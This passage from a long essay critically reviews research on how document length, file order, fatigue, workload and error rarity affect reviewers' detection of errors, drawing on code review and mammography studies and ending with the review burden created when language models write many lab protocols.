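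The chart also combines all document types. Kelly and his co-authors fitted a curve to the defect density at each stage of development, which gives about 1.7 defects per page for requirements and 0.3 for code. If the longer inspections tended to be of code, the density would have fallen with length even if length did not affect how well inspectors found defects.

### What defects per line can't tell

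The best-known limits on the length of a review come from a study at Cisco. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, 50 developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product over ten months, which gave 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines in total. Smart Bear Software analysed the data. It also sold Code Collaborator, the tool that the developers used for the reviews, so it had a commercial interest in showing that lightweight reviews work. The article recommends three limits:

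- Size: 200 lines at a time is a good limit and 400 is the maximum.
- Speed: 400 to 500 lines an hour is about as fast as anyone should go.
- Session length: a reviewer should stop after 60 minutes (the closing summary allows 60 to 90).

The article derives the third limit from the other two, because reviewing 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes one hour. It then cites this result's agreement with general experience of concentrated work as support for the whole study.

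The article openly omits its statistical methods, how the analysts handled differences between reviews, and how they identified defects that nobody had logged. It refers readers to a book, *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, for these details. The totals work out to an average of 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the recommended maximum. Either many of the reviews were far too long by the article's own standard, or a few enormous ones raised the average.

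The limit on size rests on a chart in which the number of defects found per thousand lines drops sharply above 200 lines. The article treats this density as a measure of how effective the reviewer was. But the density would drop in much the same way if size had nothing to do with the number of defects found. Here is what happens if every review finds exactly five:

| Lines reviewed | Defects found | Found per thousand lines | Effectiveness if the code has 50 defects per thousand lines | Effectiveness if every change has 10 defects |
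|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 50 | 100% | 50% |
| 200 | 5 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| 400 | 5 | 12.5 | 25% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 10% | 50% |

The last two columns describe very different reviewers. One finds a much smaller share of the defects as the change grows. The other always finds half the defects, but the large changes have fewer defects per line. A plot of the third column against the first looks the same in both cases. This is the ratio problem. Size is on the horizontal axis and also in the denominator on the vertical axis, so the curve tends to fall whatever the reviewers do.

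Laitenberger and colleagues point out the same flaw in one of the 1987 Bell Laboratories papers, and it also affects the JPL chart and part of the NASA re-analysis.

Large changes may really have fewer defects per line. Laitenberger and his co-authors cite several studies, described by Les Hatton, in which larger artifacts had proportionally fewer defects. This also makes sense because large changes often contain little new work. A developer who moves a thousand lines from one file to another has few opportunities to make new mistakes. The equivalent in a protocol might be six pages of standard washing steps copied from a kit manual.

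Smart Bear faced this ambiguity itself. In about 15 percent of the reviews, the author had added explanatory notes before the reviewers started, and these reviews found hardly any defects. This could mean that the authors had fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or that the notes had stopped the reviewers from thinking. The analysts read 300 of these reviews and chose the first explanation. So they took a low defect density to mean clean code when the author had written notes, but poor reviewing when the change was long. The article describes no similar check on the reviews of long changes.

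The Cisco limits may still be sensible. We would expect the pattern if reviewers run out of time on long changes, and in the two-hour example above, the number of errors found per page drops for that reason. But the chart is weak evidence for the pattern, and the 200-line figure shouldn't carry over to other kinds of artifact.

### Less attention to later parts

Reviewers often read material in the order it is presented. Bacchelli (2022) summarises a 2017 study he published with Baum and Schneider, in which reviewers started with the first file on the screen in more than half of reviews. Almost 40 percent of their moves were to the next file in order. On GitHub and similar sites that order is alphabetical, so a file's name can determine whether a reviewer reads it while fresh or at the end of the review.

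In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's position affects the review it gets. In 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, later files received fewer comments, even after the researchers controlled for the number of changed lines, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test. Because this could simply mean that later files had fewer problems, they also ran an experiment.

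In the experiment, 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a code change made up of five files of 44 to 63 lines each. The researchers had planted defects in two of the files without telling the participants. One defect was in a discount rule. According to the comment above the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 received a 10 percent discount, but the code left out level 2. The other defect was in a list of shipping costs by country, where a missing "break" instruction made the program continue from the British rate into the default one, which doubled the British price.

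At random, some participants saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the others saw them the other way round.

| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Each row compares the same defect in the same file, so differences between files can't explain the result. For the discount rule, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Fregnan and his co-authors describe it as 64 percent lower odds. The odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who didn't. They were 34/22, or 1.55, when the file came first and 18/32, or 0.56, when it came last. The chance of finding the defect fell less, by about two fifths, from 61 to 36 percent.

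The difference for the missing break was smaller and could easily be due to chance. Fregnan and his co-authors suggest that the two defects take different amounts of effort to find. Finding the mistake in the discount rule requires reading the comment, understanding the code and seeing that they don't match. A missing break is a familiar pattern that programmers can notice without understanding the rest of the code. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but it fits the way people read. If it's right, a reviewer near the end of a protocol would probably still notice a wrong unit, but might well skip the calculation that would reveal a wrong dilution.

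Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Part of the loss at the end may again come from having less time per page, though here the reviewers chose to divide their time unevenly. Most didn't seem to realise that a file's position mattered. When the researchers showed them the defects afterwards, 73 percent said the discount file's position had not affected whether they found the mistake. A reviewer who says he read the whole protocol equally carefully is probably sincere, but his saying so isn't strong evidence that he did.

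The change was only about 250 lines long. Reviewers' attention could fall much further over a long protocol, but the experiment compared only the two ends of the change, so it doesn't show how the decline progressed between them.

In the histories of real projects, the effect of position looks much smaller. *Does Order Matter* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. It looked at the next pull request that changed each file and, if that change included a bug fix to the file, assumed that the earlier review had missed a defect. By this measure, reviewers missed defects in 56.7 percent of files in first position and 61.5 percent of files in thirtieth position. The average position was 8.95 for files that later needed a fix and 8.58 for the others, a tiny difference that is statistically significant with this much data.

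The percentages look alarming partly because they cover only files that somebody changed again soon afterwards. They exclude files that nobody needed to change, many of which were presumably fine. Some of the fixes will also have repaired defects that predated the review.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the comparison between positions. A file can be thirtieth only in a pull request with at least 30 files, so comparing first position with thirtieth partly compares small pull requests with large ones. Rahman and his co-authors didn't control for how complex each file was or how often developers changed it. In their earlier survey of 1,355 developers, 58 percent said they don't follow the alphabetical order, so a file's position is only a rough guide to when somebody read it. These problems could hide a larger effect or create a small one where none exists. Fregnan's experiment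 is better evidence on whether position matters, at least for one kind of defect.

Rahman and his co-authors also say that experiment found reviewers were 64 percent more likely to detect bugs in the first file. They confuse odds with probability and leave out the defect for which the experiment found no clear effect.

Their results on pull request size are more informative about how reviewers spread their attention. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7 percent, which compounds to 60 percent over ten additional files. This could happen without reviewers missing more defects, since the odds would also fall if every pull request attracted a fixed number of comments. But most files in a large pull request may get through review without any visible sign that somebody thought about them.

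Files from the smallest pull requests needed later fixes more often than files from mid-sized ones. More than 60 percent of files from pull requests with two or three files later needed a fix, compared with 35 percent at ten files and more than 59 percent at over 20. Rahman and his co-authors suggest that very small changes don't give reviewers enough context. Another possibility is that many small pull requests are quick repairs to code that already causes trouble, and the next change to such code is likely to be another repair. The researchers warn against treating ten files as an ideal size.

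Files that received review comments were no less likely to need a fix later. After the researchers allowed for the size of the pull request, files that later needed a fix had 17 percent higher odds of having received a comment in review. Comments may still be useful, because reviewers tend to comment on files that look risky, and many comments are about style. But the number of comments is a poor indication that somebody has checked a part of a protocol properly, and twelve comments on the first five pages are little evidence that anyone checked page 20.

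### Errors that require comparing distant parts

A reviewer who gives every page the same time and attention could still do worse on a long document. The 120 steps in the example protocol make 7,140 possible pairs, compared with 1,770 for a 60-step protocol. Only a small fraction of these pairs could conflict, and if each step depends on one or two earlier ones, the number of real connections may grow only in proportion to length. But connected steps also get farther apart. Two steps picked at random are about 20 steps apart on average in a 60-step protocol and about 40 steps, or eight pages, apart in a 120-step protocol.

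If distant-dependency errors are harder to find than others, a larger share of them lowers effectiveness even if the reviewer doesn't change. Suppose a reviewer finds 70 percent of the errors visible in one place and 20 percent of those that depend on two distant places. On average, he finds 65 percent of the errors in a protocol where one of the ten is distant, and 50 percent where four of the ten are.

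Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, studied how reviewers find defects like these. Fifty software developers, nearly all professionals, each reviewed three changes to a text editor. The smallest change had 31 lines and three defects. The other two had 233 and 490 lines and about ten defects each. Six of the 22 defects were distant-dependency errors, which the researchers call "delocalized".

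Afterwards, 45 of the developers took a test of working memory, the short-term store people use while thinking. They had to solve sums and remember a letter after each one. Those who did well tended to find more of the delocalized defects. The relationship was moderate, and there was almost none for other defects.

The comparison was observational, because researchers can't assign people a better memory, and people who score well may differ in other ways. But if they had just been more able or more diligent, they should also have found more of the ordinary defects. The contrast between the two types of defect suggests that having to hold one part of the code in mind while reading another is part of what makes review difficult. The relationship is too weak to justify choosing reviewers by their memory, and Baum and colleagues take this as reassurance that people with average memories can review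 well.

They also found that reviewers were more effective on the small change. To make the comparison fair, they used the same type of defect in both sizes. One part of the code defined an operation that moves a column, with the old position first and the new position second. Another part called it with the positions swapped. Each part looks reasonable alone, like the two volumes in steps 14 and 97. The small change had one such swap, and one of the large changes had two. Because the researchers knew where the defects were, they could count how many people found each one, which avoids the ratio problem.

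This is better evidence that length lowers effectiveness than the Cisco or JPL charts, but it doesn't isolate one cause. The large changes were more complex as well as longer. Participants chose how long to spend, so they may have given the large changes less time per line. Everyone reviewed the small change first, which gave them some practice before the large ones but also meant they were fresher for the small one.

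The experiment also tested whether placing related parts of a change next to each other helps reviewers. The results slightly favored doing so but were inconclusive, and fewer people took part than the researchers had planned.

Splitting a long change into shorter ones is a common suggestion. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 28 developers and students. All of them first practised by adding three small features to the program they would review, a version of the game Pac-Man with about 3,000 lines of code. Half then received a single pull request that mixed a new feature with a reorganisation of existing code. The other half received the same changes as two pull requests, one for each purpose.

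The people who received separate pull requests reported fewer false alarms, but they didn't find more defects or understand the purpose of the changes better. With only 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. It also didn't test length directly, since the treatment sorted the changes by topic but left the total amount to read the same. This may be why it reduced false alarms, which often come from misunderstanding what a piece of code is for, without helping people find more defects.

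Splitting a protocol can even make distant-dependency errors harder to find if it separates the parts that conflict. If a laboratory divided the example protocol into RNA extraction and qPCR and gave each half to a different person, one reviewer would see a 20 µl reserve and the other would see a step that takes 50 µl from a reserve, so neither would have a reason to object.

### Steps 14 and 97

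All three effects of length make it harder to notice that the scientist sets aside only 20 µl of each lysate in step 14, on page 3, but needs 50 µl in step 97, on page 20.

The reviewer can't find the error before page 20, however carefully he reads page 3, because nothing is wrong until then. By page 20 he has covered five sixths of the protocol and may be giving each page less time than he gave the first few. If he skims step 97, the step and its volume look ordinary, and he moves on. To notice the error, he has to stop and ask whether enough of the sample is left, and people in Fregnan's experiment seem to have made that kind of effort less often at the end.

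Even if the reviewer reads step 97 closely, he needs the earlier volume, and most of the 82 steps in between have volumes, times and temperatures of their own. By contrast, Baum's participants had to connect parts of a change at most a few hundred lines long. Hardly anyone will remember "20 µl" over 17 pages, so the habit of going back to check probably helps more than a good memory.

The effects of these difficulties multiply. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer of a 12-page version of the protocol has an 80 percent chance of reading the later step closely and, if he does, a 50 percent chance of remembering or looking up the earlier volume. He then finds the conflict 40 percent of the time. If the full 24 pages reduce those chances to 60 and 25 percent, he finds it 15 percent of the time. Two moderate losses can therefore make a difficult error much harder to find.

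Looking back at earlier steps also takes time. If 60 of the steps use something prepared in an earlier step, and it takes a minute to find the earlier step and compare the two, the checks take an hour. In a two-hour review, that leaves two and a half minutes a page for everything else.

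## Fatigue, daily workload and rare errors

A reviewer who slows down and looks back at earlier steps has to concentrate for longer and may miss more errors as he tires. The evidence for this is mixed. In laboratory experiments, people watching for faint signals miss more of them after about half an hour. Professionals' performance on real checking tasks declines much less over an hour or two, if at all, but their errors seem to rise near the end of long shifts. People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, and this has little to do with how long they have worked.

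### Three kinds of decline

People use the word "fatigue" for a decline during one sitting, for a decline over a whole day or shift, and for the lower care a person may take over each item when there are many to get through. A long queue can make someone careless even if he isn't tired. Here are comparisons that would isolate each effect:

| Decline | Reviewers to compare | What must be the same for both |
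|---|---|---|
| During one sitting | Those who have just started and those who have been checking for an hour | The pages and the minutes spent on each |
| Over a day or shift | Those in their first hour of work and those in their tenth | The pages, the minutes spent on each and the time since the last break |
| Under a heavy load | Those with two protocols waiting and those with twenty | The pages, the minutes spent on each and the hours already worked |

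Ordinary reviews don't allow these comparisons. Page 20 of the example protocol comes late in both the document and the sitting, and by then the reviewer may have sped up. Fregnan's participants, who found one of the two planted defects less often when it was in the last file, faced the same three disadvantages. Workload is especially hard to separate from reading speed, because someone with twice as many items to check in the same hours has half the time for each.

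Medical screening avoids part of this problem because each patient's images are a separate case, and readers don't need to remember the first case to judge the fortieth. If their performance declines over a batch of cases, document length can't be the cause, though faster reading still could be.

### Mackworth's clock

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as a person keeps watching or checking without a break. The British military noticed it during the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss submarines after about 30 minutes and aircraft after about 45. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) recount the history in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of the usual one. They did worse after half an hour,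 and he recommended limiting such work to 30 minutes.

Psychologists have since found the same effect in many similar tasks. According to the reviews that Taylor-Phillips and her co-authors cite, the effect is largest when events come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a remembered standard. Psychologists disagree about whether performance declines because the task uses up people's attention or because it bores them.

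These experiments influenced workplace rules. The English cervical screening programme called for breaks every 10 to 15 minutes, and European airport security rules limit continuous viewing of baggage images to about 20 to 30 minutes.

A protocol reviewer has some advantages over Mackworth's observers. An observer who looked away for a second lost the signal for good, but text such as "30 ml" stays on the page. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between brief signals and medical images, which remain on the screen until the expert moves on. The reviewer can also set his own pace, reread a paragraph and stop when he likes.

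Reading may be harder in other ways. Readers can get to the end of a page without noticing that they took little of it in. Comparing step 97 with a volume from step 14 also relies on memory, and the decrement tends to be large in tasks that do. So some decline in protocol review is plausible, but there is no good reason to expect it at 30 minutes.

Few researchers have looked for the decrement in real work. Taylor-Phillips and her co-authors found 608 studies of it in a medical database, but only four from real settings. One was the wartime radar report. Another added simulated aircraft to live air traffic data and found no decline among 16 operators. In a third, some airport baggage screeners worked for the usual 20 minutes and others for up to an hour, with breaks when they wanted them. The two groups detected about the same share of simulated threats. There was some sign of a decline over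 time when bags came through quickly, but little when they came through more slowly. The fourth study was of Norwegian breast screening.

### Mammograms late in a batch

The largest experiment on fatigue in skilled checking took place in English breast screening. Two readers independently examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Both normally work through a batch in the same order, so if fatigue makes them less accurate towards the end, it affects both readings of the same women's mammograms.

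Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested a simple remedy in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*. A computer randomly assigned each of 37,688 batches to be read by both readers in the same order or by the two readers starting from opposite ends. Starting from opposite ends gave every woman at least one relatively fresh reader. The trial covered 1,194,147 women, 46 screening centres and 360 readers.

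Changing the order made no measurable difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88 percent of women when they used opposite orders and 0.87 percent when they used the same order. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The trial therefore had enough data to rule out the increase the researchers had hoped for, which was 0.05 points, or one more cancer found for every 2,000 women.

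Comparing the same reading order with opposite orders is a weak test of whether readers tire. Suppose each reader finds 90 percent of cancers in the first half of a batch and 80 percent in the second half, and the two readers' misses are independent. If they read in the same order, together they find 99 percent of the early cancers and 96 percent of the late ones, or 97.5 percent overall. If they read in opposite orders, they find 98 percent, only half a percentage point more, despite the substantial decline in each reader. Even if each reader fell from 90 to 60 percent, using opposite orders would raise the number of cancers found by only about 5 percent, or 0.04 percentage points in the detection rate, which is within the trial's confidence interval.

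Comparing positions within a batch gives more direct evidence. The odds that the first reader would detect a cancer were nearly identical for the first case and the fortieth (odds ratio 0.987, interval 0.929 to 1.048). But the share of women recalled fell from 6.4 percent at the first position to 4.6 percent at the fortieth, so readers raised fewer false alarms without finding noticeably fewer cancers.

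The trial has some limitations. A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, and the researchers didn't record breaks or hours worked. Thirteen percent of women in the intervention group didn't get the planned arrangement. At 30 of the centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, although the result was the same at the 16 where they couldn't.

Readers often went straight from one batch to the next, so the 2024 analysis could include runs of up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. A run of 200 took most readers over two hours. The analysis also counted cancers that caused symptoms within three years of screening, which gave some information on what both readers had missed.

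| | First cases | 200th case |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 4.66% | 3.24% |
| Average time per woman | 73.7 seconds | 55.1 seconds |
| Cancers detected | | No significant change |

Readers got a quarter faster and raised fewer false alarms as they worked through a batch. This happened whether they read the batch forwards or backwards, so differences between the women at each end can't explain it. Taylor-Phillips and her co-authors conclude that screening programmes should let experts work for as long as they choose.

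"No significant change" is still compatible with a small decline. Each additional five women multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998, with an interval of 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, this compounds to a fall in the odds of about 8 percent, with an interval from a 21 percent fall to a 3 percent rise.

A small decline is what Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) found in Norway, in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*. They analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. After adjusting for the time of day, the day of the week and differences between radiologists, they estimated these figures:

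| Position in batch | Share of known cancers detected | Share of healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 94.8% |
| 60 | 87.7% | 95.2% |
| 150 | 85.9% | 95.9% |
| 300 | 82.4% | 96.8% |

Individual readers detected 4.0 cancers per thousand readings at position 10 and 3.6 at position 200, a drop of 10 percent. That drop is well within the English study's interval, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

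The Norwegian radiologists also sped up, from a median of 35 seconds per case at position 10 to 23 seconds at position 150. Backmann and colleagues estimate that reading time accounted for 17 percent of the effect of position on cancers detected, which would mean that most of the decline had other causes.

A decline in the readers' performance may not explain all of this, because some centres seem to have moved suspicious cases to the front of the batch. Cases read in batches of one had 47.7 detected cancers per thousand readings, compared with 3.6 in the largest batches. The researchers excluded the first three positions for this reason, but cancers may still have been more common among the earlier remaining cases.

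Another problem would have the opposite effect, making the decline look smaller than it was. The Norwegian analysis included a cancer only if at least one of the two readers had flagged it, so it left out those that both missed late in a batch.

Laboratory studies of other images found similar patterns. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues re-analysed six of these studies, each with 8 to 22 participants, in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (2014). According to Backmann and colleagues, readers detected less and raised fewer false alarms as they went through 60 bone X-rays or 100 chest images, but not in sets of 27 to 50 mammograms.

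The mammography studies are reason to doubt that a competent protocol reviewer becomes unreliable after an hour. They are weaker evidence about whether he can keep tracing connections for that long, since a radiologist usually finishes a case in about a minute. The fall in recalls may also be a warning. A radiologist who recalls fewer women mostly spares healthy people further tests, but a protocol reviewer who raises fewer doubts late in the day might be missing real errors.

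### Long shifts and heavy workloads

Evidence of harm is stronger for long shifts than for long sittings. The review article *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study by Ruutiainen and colleagues of 8,062 images that ten trainee radiologists had interpreted during shifts of more than ten hours. About 2 percent of their reports from the last two hours had a major discrepancy with the final interpretation, compared with 1 percent earlier in the shift. A discrepancy is a disagreement with a later reader, so it can be a missed problem or a false alarm.

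The same review includes a much larger study, in which Hanna and colleagues analysed 2,922,377 examinations. Radiologists had more major discrepancies on longer shifts, later in a shift and when they had more examinations to read. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites research in which radiologists' errors peaked between 10 and 12 hours into a shift.

Working at night seems to matter less than the number of hours. The same article gives major discrepancy rates of 0.13 percent by day and 0.14 percent overnight for ordinary X-rays, ultrasound and CT scans. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rate rose from 0.15 percent by day to 0.23 percent overnight, which is about one extra major discrepancy in 1,250 examinations.

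Some studies find no increase in errors. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior doctors corrected a slightly smaller share of emergency reports at night than by day, though the difference could be due to chance. The night staff wrote about 20 reports an hour and the day staff about 26, so the extra time per report may have made up for tiredness. The hospital also limited shifts to 12 hours and required a day of rest before each night shift.

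Time of day is a poor measure of fatigue. A study of 2,947 ankle X-rays, *Reporting Discrepancy Resolved by Findings and Time*, found more minor discrepancies in reports from between 8 p.m. and midnight. But the study had no record of how long each doctor had been working, and a doctor reading an X-ray at 9 p.m. could be in the first hour of a shift or the thirteenth.

The effect of workload is even harder to isolate. Radiologists with more examinations to read may also have less time for each, work later into the shift, or see sicker patients. Hanna's result is a reason to worry about workload, but it doesn't establish that having more to read makes people careless when they have enough time for each item.

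Some laws limit daily workload. In the United States, a laboratory worker may examine no more than 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours, which allows just under five minutes per slide over an eight-hour day. The limit protects the time available for each slide as well as the worker's attention, and it doesn't imply that accuracy drops sharply after the 100th. A biologist who reads one protocol a day has a far smaller workload, but one who approves every protocol from an automated laboratory might approach this volume.

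### The 60-to-90-minute rule for code

The evidence is weak for the common advice that programmers should stop reviewing after 60 to 90 minutes because they will find little after that. The Cisco study got its 60-minute limit by dividing its recommended review size by its recommended speed. In NASA's data, reviewers found more defects in longer meetings, probably because they covered more material.

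Even good records of when reviewers find defects could be misleading about fatigue, because a reviewer who isn't tired also finds fewer defects as fewer remain. If a reviewer keeps rereading six pages containing ten errors with constant attention, and the search model has the same values as before (A = 1 and τ = 10 minutes per page), he finds on average 6.3 errors in the first hour, 2.3 in the second and 0.9 in the third.

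To test the one-hour rule properly, an experimenter would have to give reviewers new material in the second hour that was as faulty as the material in the first. Half the reviewers would get the two sets in the opposite order, and everyone would spend the same time per page. If they found a smaller share of the defects in the second hour, fatigue would be a likely cause. Stopping after an hour may still be sensible, since a rest takes little time and people may dislike reading code for longer.

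*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 code reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one, all from Chromium OS, Google's operating system for laptops. Reviewers who had taken part in more reviews were less likely to catch the defect, even after the researchers accounted for the number of directories in the change, the complexity of the file and other factors.

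Paul and his co-authors suggest three explanations. People who review a lot may become less careful, which the researchers call review fatigue, or they may have less time for each review. Security defects may also require special knowledge that people don't gain from ordinary reviews. The researchers don't claim to know which explanation is right, but they recommend that managers avoid overloading anyone.

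Fatigue is hard to establish here because the study counted all the reviews a person had ever done on the project. Someone with 500 reviews over five years may have done only one that day, while a newcomer with 20 may have done them all that week. Reviewing experience was also closely correlated with experience of writing code, so the researchers kept only reviewing experience in the model. The result could therefore apply to senior developers in general rather than to people who review a lot.

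Senior developers may also get code with harder defects. The kinds of defect in the two groups of reviews were very different:

| Kind of defect | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor checking of input | 9 | 72 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

The researchers found the caught defects by searching review comments for words such as "overflow" and the missed ones in a list of security bugs, so the proportions in the table aren't detection rates. Still, a reviewer can recognise a dangerous function from one line, but has to follow the code to see that a program is using something it has already released. The model had no variable for the kind of defect, so experienced reviewers would seem worse at reviewing if they handled more code with defects of the second kind.

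Familiarity with the material, by contrast, seemed to help. Reviewers were more likely to catch a defect if they had done a larger share of that file's earlier reviews, or if they and the author had often reviewed each other's work. So the study doesn't show that experience is harmful, and it would be a mistake to use it as a reason to give protocols to beginners.

### When errors are rare

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises a visual search experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images had one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did. In a thousand images, that is 35 misses out of 500 targets at the higher prevalence and 3 out of 10 at the lower.

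This could happen for two broad reasons. People might get worse at telling targets from everything else, or they might require more evidence before they report one. Researchers can use signal detection theory to separate these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as misses. People who get worse at recognizing targets will tend to make more errors of both kinds, while people who require more evidence will miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms.

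The evidence mostly favours a stricter threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold was much stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but people's ability to tell targets from other things hardly changed (0.13 standard deviations, with an interval of −0.11 to 0.37).

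The 1.8 is probably too high, although the direction of the effect is well established. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals are less likely to publish weak results. Caruso and colleagues also couldn't get usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

People may also stop looking sooner when they expect to find nothing. In Wolfe's account of the effect, people have one threshold for calling something a target and another for giving up the search. Eye-tracking studies support this, since people often miss rare targets they never looked straight at.

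Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for a T among L shapes in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10 percent of displays for some people and 50 percent for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. Mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect in the majority of analyses. Statistical models of the missed targets fitted far worse without mind wandering than without prevalence.

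Researchers can't randomly assign people to mind-wander, so something else may have caused both the wandering and the misses. The two explanations may also apply to different conditions. Dewis and colleagues never told people whether their answers were right. In Caruso's analysis, the threshold moved further when people got this feedback after every display, perhaps because they were repeatedly told that "no target" was the correct answer.

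Nobody tells a protocol reviewer after each step whether he judged it correctly, so laboratory experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate how much his threshold would shift. In some classification experiments without feedback, people did the opposite and widened their idea of what counted as a target. A protocol reviewer who did this would start to report trivial matters as errors when he stopped finding real ones. Most search experiments haven't found this widening, however.

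Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that both trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect. In experiments on finding cancerous blood cells, experts and novices both became stricter about calling a cell cancerous when targets were rare, but only if they received feedback.

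The effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of them, inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, increased detection, and it also caused more false alarms.

The prevalence effect may partly explain what happens during a batch of mammograms. A radiologist who has just seen 60 healthy women may expect the next one to be healthy. Backmann and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the decline in Norway. It would fit the fall in false alarms better than tiredness alone, since a reader who was only becoming less accurate would probably recall more healthy women.

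### If most protocols are correct

Language models may eventually write protocols with very few errors. That would help laboratories, but the prevalence effect could reduce the benefit.

To see how, suppose that each step in a protocol gives the reviewer some level of suspicion. Correct steps have an average suspicion of 0 and wrong steps an average of 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer reports any step above his threshold. With a lenient threshold of 1.5, he reports 84 percent of wrong steps and 6.7 percent of correct ones. With a strict threshold of 2.5, he reports 50 percent of wrong steps and 0.6 percent of correct ones. These numbers are invented, but they give the following results for a 120-step protocol in which each error affects one step:

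| Errors present | Threshold | Errors found, on average | Escaped errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Lenient | 8.4 | 1.6 | 7.3 |
| 10 | Strict | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | Lenient | 0.84 | 0.16 | 8.0 |
| 1 | Strict | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.7 |

The lenient reviewer is right more than half the time when he questions a step with ten errors present, but with only one present, he raises more than nine false alarms for every error he finds. His colleagues will probably get annoyed, and he'll spend time looking up steps that turn out to be fine. It would be natural for him to become stricter about which steps he questions.

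If he does, a tenfold drop in errors reduces escaped errors only about threefold, from 1.6 to 0.5 per protocol. Anyone who assumed the reviewer would still find 84 percent of errors would expect 0.16 to escape, about a third of the true number.

Errors could become much rarer than this. If one protocol in ten had a single error, one step in 1,200 would be wrong. Most of the experiments in Caruso's analysis had a target in 2 to 5 percent of displays, so they provide little evidence about how people behave at such low rates. Even if the strict reviewer still found half of the errors, he would find only one in every 20 protocols. At two hours per protocol, he would read for 40 hours and raise about 15 false alarms for each error he found.

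The laboratory would also struggle to notice that he had become stricter. The strict reviewer has a 36 percent chance of finding nothing in 20 protocols and the lenient one has a 17 percent chance, so either could easily produce 20 clean reports.

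## When machines write faster than people can check

A language model that makes fewer errors per protocol than a scientist can still leave a laboratory with more undetected errors if it writes many more protocols. The hours available for review don't grow with the number of drafts, so each draft gets less time or some get none. Software companies already have this problem. Researchers have measured how review changed there, but they know much less about how many defects reviewers missed.

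### Twenty reviewer-hours a week

Suppose a research group can spend 20 hours a week on review. Its members read 24-page protocols with ten errors each, like the invented example, and spend four hours on each one, or 10 minutes a page. They can check five protocols a week, which is enough while scientists write them, but then a language model starts to supply 20 a week.

Reviewing 20 protocols for four hours each takes 80 hours. The group can leave 15 waiting, find another 60 hours, use 15 without checking them, or spend one hour on each, which is 2.5 minutes a page. The table shows the weekly results of each choice, using the search model with the same illustrative values as before (A = 1 and τ = 10 minutes per page).

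| Choice | Protocols released | Reviewer-hours | Errors found | Escaped errors per released protocol | Escaped errors per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave 15 waiting | 5 | 20 | 32 | 3.7 | 18 |
| Add reviewers | 20 | 80 | 126 | 3.7 | 74 |
| Skip 15 checks | 20 | 20 | 32 | 3.7 in five, 10 in fifteen | 168 |
| Cut each review to one hour | 20 | 20 | 44 | 7.8 | 156 |

Before the language model arrived, reviewers missed about 18 errors each week. With one-hour reviews, they miss about 156. They would miss 74 even if they spent four hours on each protocol, because there are now four times as many protocols. The other 82 are due to the shorter reviews, which raise the number of missed errors per protocol from about 3.7 to 7.8.

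The group's reviewers now find 44 errors a week instead of 32, so a manager who counts the errors found will think review has improved.

Reviewing all 20 protocols for one hour each lets through slightly fewer errors than reviewing five for four hours each and skipping the other 15, because a reviewer finds more errors in the first hour on a protocol than in the fourth. But if the group skips 15, everyone can know which protocols haven't been reviewed. If it reviews all 20 for an hour each, every protocol is approved, though the average one still has nearly eight of its ten errors.

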